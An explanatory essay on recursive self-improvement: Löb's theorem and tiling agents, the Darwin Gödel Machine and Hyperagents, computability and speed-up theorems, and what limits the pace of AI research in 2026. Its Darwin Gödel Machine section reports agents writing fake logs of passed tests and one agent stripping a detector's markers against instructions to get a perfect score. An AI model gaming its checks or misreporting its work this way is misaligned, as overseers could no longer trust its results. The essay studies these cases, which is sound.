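In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to programs that build successors. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. An agent "tiles" if it approves building agents very like itself, which approve similar agents in turn. A short page on the online forum LessWrong, *tiling agents*, describes the problem as how the first agent can trust later ones to keep similar goals.

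Suppose an agent A does something only if F proves that it is safe. A is considering whether to build A′, a faster agent that follows exactly the same rule:

1. Before it builds A′, A has to prove that whatever A′ does will be safe.
2. A can't examine every future action of A′ in advance. If it could, it would have little reason to build a faster agent. It knows only that A′ will act after finding a proof in F.
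3. So A needs to prove, for actions it hasn't examined, that if F proves an action safe, then the action is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, F proves this only about actions that it already proves safe. A therefore can't approve A′.

This is known as the Löbian obstacle. A has to reject a successor that uses A's own standard of proof, whereas the limit on proof-checking gates makes them miss some good successors because they are unusual or complicated. The obstacle would also affect a Gödel machine that tried to justify a new proof searcher by arguing that whatever the new searcher proved would be true.

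One way around this problem is to give each successor a weaker logic. If program A uses a system F plus the axiom that everything F proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses F alone. That successor can trust only a program with a still weaker logic. A designer who wants ten generations could start by adding ten such axioms to F, each stating that everything the previous system proves is true, but the last generation could not approve a successor of its own kind. This might be enough for a task with a deadline, but not for indefinite self-improvement.

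Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the loss of strength, but said that these only partly solved the underlying problem. Another 2013 paper by Yudkowsky shows how too much trust can go wrong. In its example, an agent must make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. If the agent trusts its successor to do so, it can leave the button alone. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button.

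A simpler approach is to keep the original checker. A′ can search for proofs by any method, while A checks each proof before anyone acts on it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so A′ still saves a lot of work. The system can improve everything except the checker, which seems a minor limitation if the checker is short and correct.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent only needs to expect that building its successor will turn out better than the alternatives, without proving that the successor is safe. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would approve successors similar to themselves, but the paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless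 decision theory. In this theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

The obstacle does limit agents that act only on proof, but people don't act only on proof, and neither do the language-model agents that companies sell. A surgeon comes to trust a trainee without proof, after watching a few hundred operations. Such evidence is much easier to get than proof, but it can mislead.

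### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that raised its own score from 20% to 50% by editing its code, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of self-rewriting but replaces proof with tests. It starts with a simple agent that consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
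2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts up to 200 programming tasks, starting with ten easy-to-run checks that it can still edit code. If it can, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

So the Darwin Gödel Machine does not require each new agent to be better than its parent. A poor agent can stay in the archive and produce good descendants later. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent replaced the last, progress was worse. Progress also slowed early when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents.

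The changes were the sort a human programmer might make. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a particular piece of text, and make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

There is some evidence that the agents improved rather than merely fitted the test. The best agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when the team gave it the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the initial agent with the same model. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a second benchmark that it had never encountered, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent.

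The second result comes from a separate run on Polyglot. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to select agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the apparent gain was therefore specific to those 50 tasks. Choosing the best of about 80 agents by their scores on a small test favours agents that were lucky on it.

Some agents also clearly gamed the test. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the research, reported that some wrote fake logs showing that they had run and passed tests. The researchers then tried to use the system to reduce this behaviour, scoring agents with a detector that looked for special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, while fake logs were still possible. The researchers caught this because the archive records every change to the code.

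The successor in Moser and colleagues' proof simulates its evaluator, but this agent only needed to be able to edit something its evaluator relied on. A developer can prevent this by keeping the logging code where the agent can't change it, but no list of precautions will cover every way a test can fail to measure what it's meant to.

### Improving the improver

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents couldn't alter it. The design also assumes that when an agent gets better at its task, it gets better at editing agents. This is reasonable when the task is programming, but an agent that learned to write better poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at changing its own code.

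Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into a single program, all of which the system can edit. They tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores on new tasks, over five runs for each system that evolved:

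| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Existing human design | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The initial agent scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't put its answers in the required format. This makes the gains look larger than they were, since some of the progress was learning the format. The system's lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. More importantly, the system did about as well without that human work.

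The team also tested whether the improvers themselves had got better. They used improvers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots to produce agents for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 attempts, these improvers produced much better graders, whereas the initial improver's median gain was zero. The evolved improvers had added features that are useful for improving almost anything, such as a memory of earlier attempts and a record of scores.

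The language models inside these agents never changed, and the tests and the method of choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they haven't shown unbounded or accelerating improvement.

A high score doesn't guarantee that an agent will have good descendants, so some researchers have changed what they measure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This is closer to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which also had to account for everything a rewrite would lead to. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate from the descendants it has already tested, while a Gödel machine would have a proof about the future.

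Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, thinks the main obstacle to systems improving themselves without people is checking their work. According to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Yang thinks a system that can't tell whether its own work is good may stop making progress after one round. Developers at Anthropic still check AI-written code line by line, the same article reports.

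This problem is more serious for some changes than for others. Anyone can confirm AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices by working through the algebra, and timing new training code shows whether it runs faster. It is much harder to test whether a new research agent chooses better experiments, because the results may take months and people may disagree about their value.

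## How far can self-improvement go within one computability class?

Self-improvement can go a long way within one computability class, because the class doesn't depend on how fast, accurate or knowledgeable a program is. A program that rewrites itself by computable steps always stays in its class, but it can become far faster, and some problems have no fastest program. Hardware and slow experiments are likely to limit it long before computability does.

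### Rewriting doesn't change the class

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers an agent that can replace any part of itself, including the parts that solve problems, test new versions and propose changes, and the interpreter that runs its code. As long as each change is a computable step, a Turing machine can keep a description of the whole agent on its tape, make the same changes one at a time, and give every answer the agent gives. This holds however many times the agent rewrites itself, even if it improves the part that proposes changes. So no such agent can rewrite itself into one that solves the halting problem.

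The choice between versions has to be computable too. For any single case of the halting problem, either a program that just prints "stops" or one that just prints "runs for ever" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is choosing between them.

Only an outside source whose answers no program could produce would extend the class of problems an agent can solve. An agent that forwarded every question to a halting oracle would solve the halting problem without any improvement to its own program. A textbook or a fixed set of training data can't have this effect, because a programmer could have copied the text into the agent at the start. Calling another language model doesn't help either, because a Turing machine can simulate that model.

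An agent can still improve forever without leaving its computability class. In one of Lu's examples, an agent with a slow method for some problem keeps a growing table of answers it has already worked out, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit.

### When can the teacher leave?

Lu mainly asks when a learner can stop relying on a teacher. Suppose a learner has to find a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every whole number. It knows that the rule uses some of the last three binary digits and gives 1 if an odd number of those digits are 1s, but it doesn't know which digits count. The teacher will give the rule's value for any number the learner asks about. The true rule uses the last two digits.

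| Number | Last three binary digits | True rule | Rule that uses only the third digit from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 |

After asking about 3, 5 and 6, the learner still can't tell these two rules apart, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determined the answer for 6. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, only the true rule fits, and the learner can then answer correctly for every number without the teacher. No method can always identify the rule in fewer than three questions, since there are eight possible rules and each answer is a single bit.

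The learner knew when to stop because it knew what form the rule would take. Lu proves that no program can take the code of any set of rules and work out which questions are enough. For example, suppose one rule always gives 0, and another gives 1 for the number n if a certain program stops within n steps, and 0 otherwise. If the program never stops, the rules are identical. If it does stop, the learner can tell them apart only by asking about a number at least as large as the number of steps the program takes. A method that always found a sufficient set of questions would therefore solve the halting problem.

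In a simulation with 12 digits instead of three, Lu also tested a learner that rewrote its own method of choosing questions. Partway through, the most common kind of number changed. After that, the learner could guarantee its answers for about 50% of the numbers it was likely to meet, averaged over the course of learning, compared with 9% for a learner whose method was frozen. But a simple, standard fixed algorithm, which always chooses the question that looks most useful at the time, reached 53% in about a ninth of the computing time.

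### Right in the end, without knowing when

A program that may revise its answers can eventually be right about every case of the halting problem, but nobody can tell in general when its answer is final. For example, a program could start by answering "true" to Goldbach's conjecture, then check even numbers one by one and switch to "false" if it finds a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, nobody can ever learn that by watching the program.

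Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that machines of this kind can settle exactly the problems that an ordinary machine could solve with a halting oracle. The extra power disappears if a program can tell when to stop, because an ordinary machine could then wait for the final answer and output it. Lu points out that a practical rule such as "stop when the score hasn't changed for several rounds" is itself a program, so an agent that uses it is back in the ordinary class and must sometimes stop too early or fail to stop. A company that has to release a product at some point therefore can't solve a larger class of problems by relying on later versions to eventually be right.

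### The fastest program, apart from a constant

In the early 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin found a single method that is nearly as fast as the best possible program for any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Levin recalls adapting the idea from Kolmogorov and Solomonoff's use of a universal machine to define complexity. The blog post *Universal Search* (2003) explains the method with the problem of finding a factor of a large number. The method lists all programs and spends half its time running the first, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on, until one of them prints a factor.

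If the fastest factoring program is number i on the list, this takes at most about 2ⁱ times as long as running that program alone. The slowdown is the same whether the number to be factored has ten digits or ten million. Therefore, if P = NP, anyone can already write a program that finds solutions to satisfiability problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist.

The penalty is also why nobody uses the method in this form. In the usual version, a program of l bits gets 2^−l of the time. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, the search takes about 10³⁰¹ times as long as running that program alone. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether the penalty must grow exponentially with program length.

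Experience can reduce the search time. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a system that made its universal search about 1,000 times faster by reusing its solutions to earlier problems. That is a large gain for one program learning from its own past, but it is equivalent to shortening the program being sought by only ten bits, because each bit removed halves the search time and 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

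Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed most of the multiplicative penalty. His method also handles problems such as multiplying matrices, for which checking an answer may take as long as working it out. It starts with any correct program for the problem, however slow, and does three jobs at the same time:

1. With 10% of the computing time, it goes through all possible proofs. It looks for a proof that some other program always gives the same output as the original and finishes within a stated time limit.
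2. With another 10%, it calculates what those time limits are for the input it has to deal with.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program that has the lowest limit so far. It does this for one step, then starts again for two steps, then four, and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up.

If p is any program with such a proof, and t(x) is its time limit on input x, the total time is at most

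5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the repeated restarts. The final run is allowed at most twice t(x) steps, and all the earlier runs together add about as many again, which makes 4 · t(x). This work gets only 80% of the machine, so it takes 5 · t(x).

The problem is now c, the time the method may need to find the proof. It doubles with every extra bit of the proof, so for a proof of 1,000 bits it is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous" and warns that the standard notation of complexity theory can hide large constants. He gives matrix multiplication as a smaller example. A method published in 1969 needs about n^2.81 steps instead of n³, but he says its constant was too large to be useful for matrices of the sizes people met in practice.

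A short program already exists that no provably correct successor could outrun by more than a factor of about five on large enough inputs, if the successor's time limit is easy to calculate. But a beginner's sorting program would be faster than it on any input that could fit in the universe. Nearly all the improvement people care about is in the constants, and we can learn little about those from these theorems.

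### Problems with no best program

Hutter's result covers only programs that come with a proof. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, without that restriction, some problems have no best program, or even a nearly best one. *Favorite Theorems* (2005) describes a problem for which any program that takes t(n) steps can be replaced by one that takes only log t(n). That program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end.

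An endless sequence of programs, each faster than the last, is possible because each program only has to be faster on all sufficiently large inputs, and the size that counts as "sufficiently large" can increase each time. The number of steps on any given input still can't keep falling forever.

Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, describes the idea behind the proofs:

1. Go through the list of all programs. Whenever one of them answers suspiciously fast on some input, define the correct answer for that input to be different. This rules the program out, so no fast program is correct. The further down the list a program is, the faster it has to be to count as suspicious.
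2. The obvious way to compute the correct answers is to simulate the programs on the list, and the earliest ones are the most expensive to simulate.
3. Each program needs ruling out only once. After some point, the first hundred programs therefore never affect the answers again.
4. A faster program can store the answers up to that point in a table and skip the first hundred simulations. A still faster one can skip the first thousand.

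A self-improving system would have trouble with the last step, because there is no general way to tell which of the first hundred programs will ever be fast enough to need ruling out, and therefore how long the table has to be. Every correct program for such a problem has a faster alternative, but Blum later proved that, for large enough speed-ups, no program can return a faster one for every correct program it is given.

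Even an endless series of successors doesn't avoid this limit. If a system could list correct programs one after another, running them all in parallel would give a program for the same problem that no program on the list beats by the required margin. By Blum's theorem, there is still a much faster program than this one.

Blum designed these problems for his proof, so we can infer little about ordinary software from them. Van Emde Boas also mentions the objection that a program which becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is useless in practice. The theorem still refutes the argument that self-improvement must end because every problem has a best program. Some other problems do have a best or nearly best program, and sorting is the standard example.

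### Where the ceilings are

Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of n different items can be in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), and each comparison has two possible outcomes. So k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, and the program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons.

| Method | Comparisons for a million items, at worst |
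|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 500 billion |
| Merge sort | 19.0 million |
| Proved minimum | 18.5 million |

For a million items, replacing bubble sort with merge sort cuts the worst-case number of comparisons by a factor of about 26,000. No successor, however intelligent, can then cut the remaining comparisons by more than another 2.5%. It could still run on better hardware. It could also sort without comparing items, for example by using the digits of whole numbers, and the bound doesn't apply to such methods. Proved limits often apply to only one kind of method.

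For most problems of practical interest, nobody has proved a useful limit on how much programs can improve. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argues that if P ≠ NP, as conjectured, some problems will always have only approximate solutions, and better ones will come only from more hardware, not more intelligence. The claim about hardware doesn't follow, because even if P ≠ NP, a cleverer program could find better approximations on the same computer or solve more of the cases that come up. Satisfiability solvers became useful largely because people kept finding better algorithms for typical formulas.

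His argument is stronger for games like checkers. A program that plays perfectly can improve only in speed and size, but few of the things people want from AI are like checkers in this way.

Physics sets limits on every kind of computer. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can't perform more than about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A current AI chip performs around 10¹⁵. Nobody expects to build anything close to Lloyd's limit, which assumes that all the matter's energy goes into computing. Erasing one bit also takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Today's chips use hundreds of millions of times as much for each operation, although one operation involves many bits. Yampolskiy rightly cites physical limits as an argument against unlimited self-improvement, but he concludes that we are probably very far from them and that a system near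 them would still look superintelligent to us.

### Do the returns have to diminish?

A system can stop improving while it is still far below every limit on its abilities. Yampolskiy expects ordinary self-improving software to make its easy gains early, with later gains becoming smaller and rarer. His example is a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time and 3% the second, and soon stop gaining anything.

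This describes compilers well because a compiler has to preserve what a program does. When it optimises itself, it produces the same output faster, using the same optimisation techniques as before. A system that could discover new techniques wouldn't have to stop improving at that point. Yampolskiy himself reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at getting better, and said in 2015 that no such software was known to exist.

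He raises several other obstacles. Small bugs that are harmless at first might accumulate over the generations until something breaks. A system's complexity might also grow faster than its ability to understand itself. These are reasonable engineering concerns, and human programmers already face both. Neither is a proven limit on self-improvement, and how serious they are will depend on the system.

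Whether returns diminish is really a question about two rates. As AI gets better, it does research faster, but the remaining discoveries may also take more work. Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of its ability takes 12 months, and every doubling of its ability doubles the speed of research. (Chalmers calls a similar assumption the proportionality thesis.) The table gives the time each doubling takes, in months:

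| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| twice as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| three times as much | 12 | 18 | 27 | 41 |

In the top row, progress speeds up so much that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so something outside the model would have to stop it. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though the AI keeps improving and does all the work itself. All three rows are compatible with computability theory, so only measurement can show which is closest to reality.

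People who call unlimited self-improvement a "bootstrap fallacy" cite the learning programs that got stuck. They also point out that chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and that even people don't get exponentially cleverer. Finally, they argue that a system learns quickly only if it has strong inductive biases, and that these biases prevent it from learning other things.

Hall's example of the scientific community answers this last argument too. One researcher may be stuck with the wrong assumptions for life, but others start from different ones, and eventually someone's assumptions fit. He makes a similar point about evolution, which should have stopped at single-celled life if the argument were right. I find this a persuasive answer to the claim that self-improvement must stop. It doesn't show that self-improvement will be fast, and Hall didn't think it would be. In his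 view, runaway improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and communities take time to develop a theory and put it into practice.

In 2007 he expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, "not programmers". Programming has instead become one of the things language models do best, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow start.

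*Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, makes a newer case for diminishing returns. It accepts that models will become central to developing their successors, but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. It attributes this to friction, because more of the work gets lost or repeated as developers add agents and computing power.

### What sets the pace in 2026?

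Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the trend is probably more informative than the exact figures.

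None of this work has yet produced an AI that builds its successor alone. Anthropic says that "we are not there yet" and that such a system is not inevitable. The company has also found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

This is what one would expect if coding is only part of the job, even if AI writes most of the code. Anthropic divides the work of building a new model into research and engineering, and engineering includes overseeing the training as well as writing code. As an illustration, if each took half the time and AI made engineering ten times as fast but left research unchanged, the whole process would be 1.8 times as fast. Even instant engineering would only double the speed.

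AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of part of Gemini's training code had the same limitation. It cut total training time by only 1%, so that part must have taken up about 5% of the total. Even a perfect version of it could have saved no more than that, and any further savings would have to come from other parts of the training process.

Outsiders can't tell from public benchmarks how strong the feedback is. Anthropic notes that AI systems could reproduce research results about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark for it fifteen months later. Such benchmarks measure what a model can do on set tasks, and an outsider can't work out from the score how much sooner the next model will arrive.

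Economists have started to model the feedback directly. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces a paper by Cunningham and colleagues that presents a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. According to the note, much of the confusion in this debate comes from people using "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. The definitions in this section are an example. An AI that designs its own successor without help meets Anthropic's definition even if each generation takes as long as the last, but it meets Yampolskiy's only if it also gets better at improving.

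Computability doesn't determine the pace of self-improvement, because the systems Anthropic describes are in the same computability class as GPT-4 with a Python interpreter. Computing power matters much more, since a lab can test only as many ideas as it has chips for. An AI could earn money to buy chips, and Hall, as reported by Yampolskiy, suggests this would be a better plan than trying to design better chips than a company like Intel. But more chips of the same kind don't make a system better at improving itself.

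Experiments are harder to speed up than thinking. If it takes a month of training to find out whether an idea works, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait a month. It can run many experiments in parallel, but not the ones that depend on earlier results. Its best way to go faster might be to find small, quick experiments that reliably predict the results of large ones. How often such experiments exist is an empirical question, and the answer probably matters more to the speed of self-improvement than any theorem about Turing machines.
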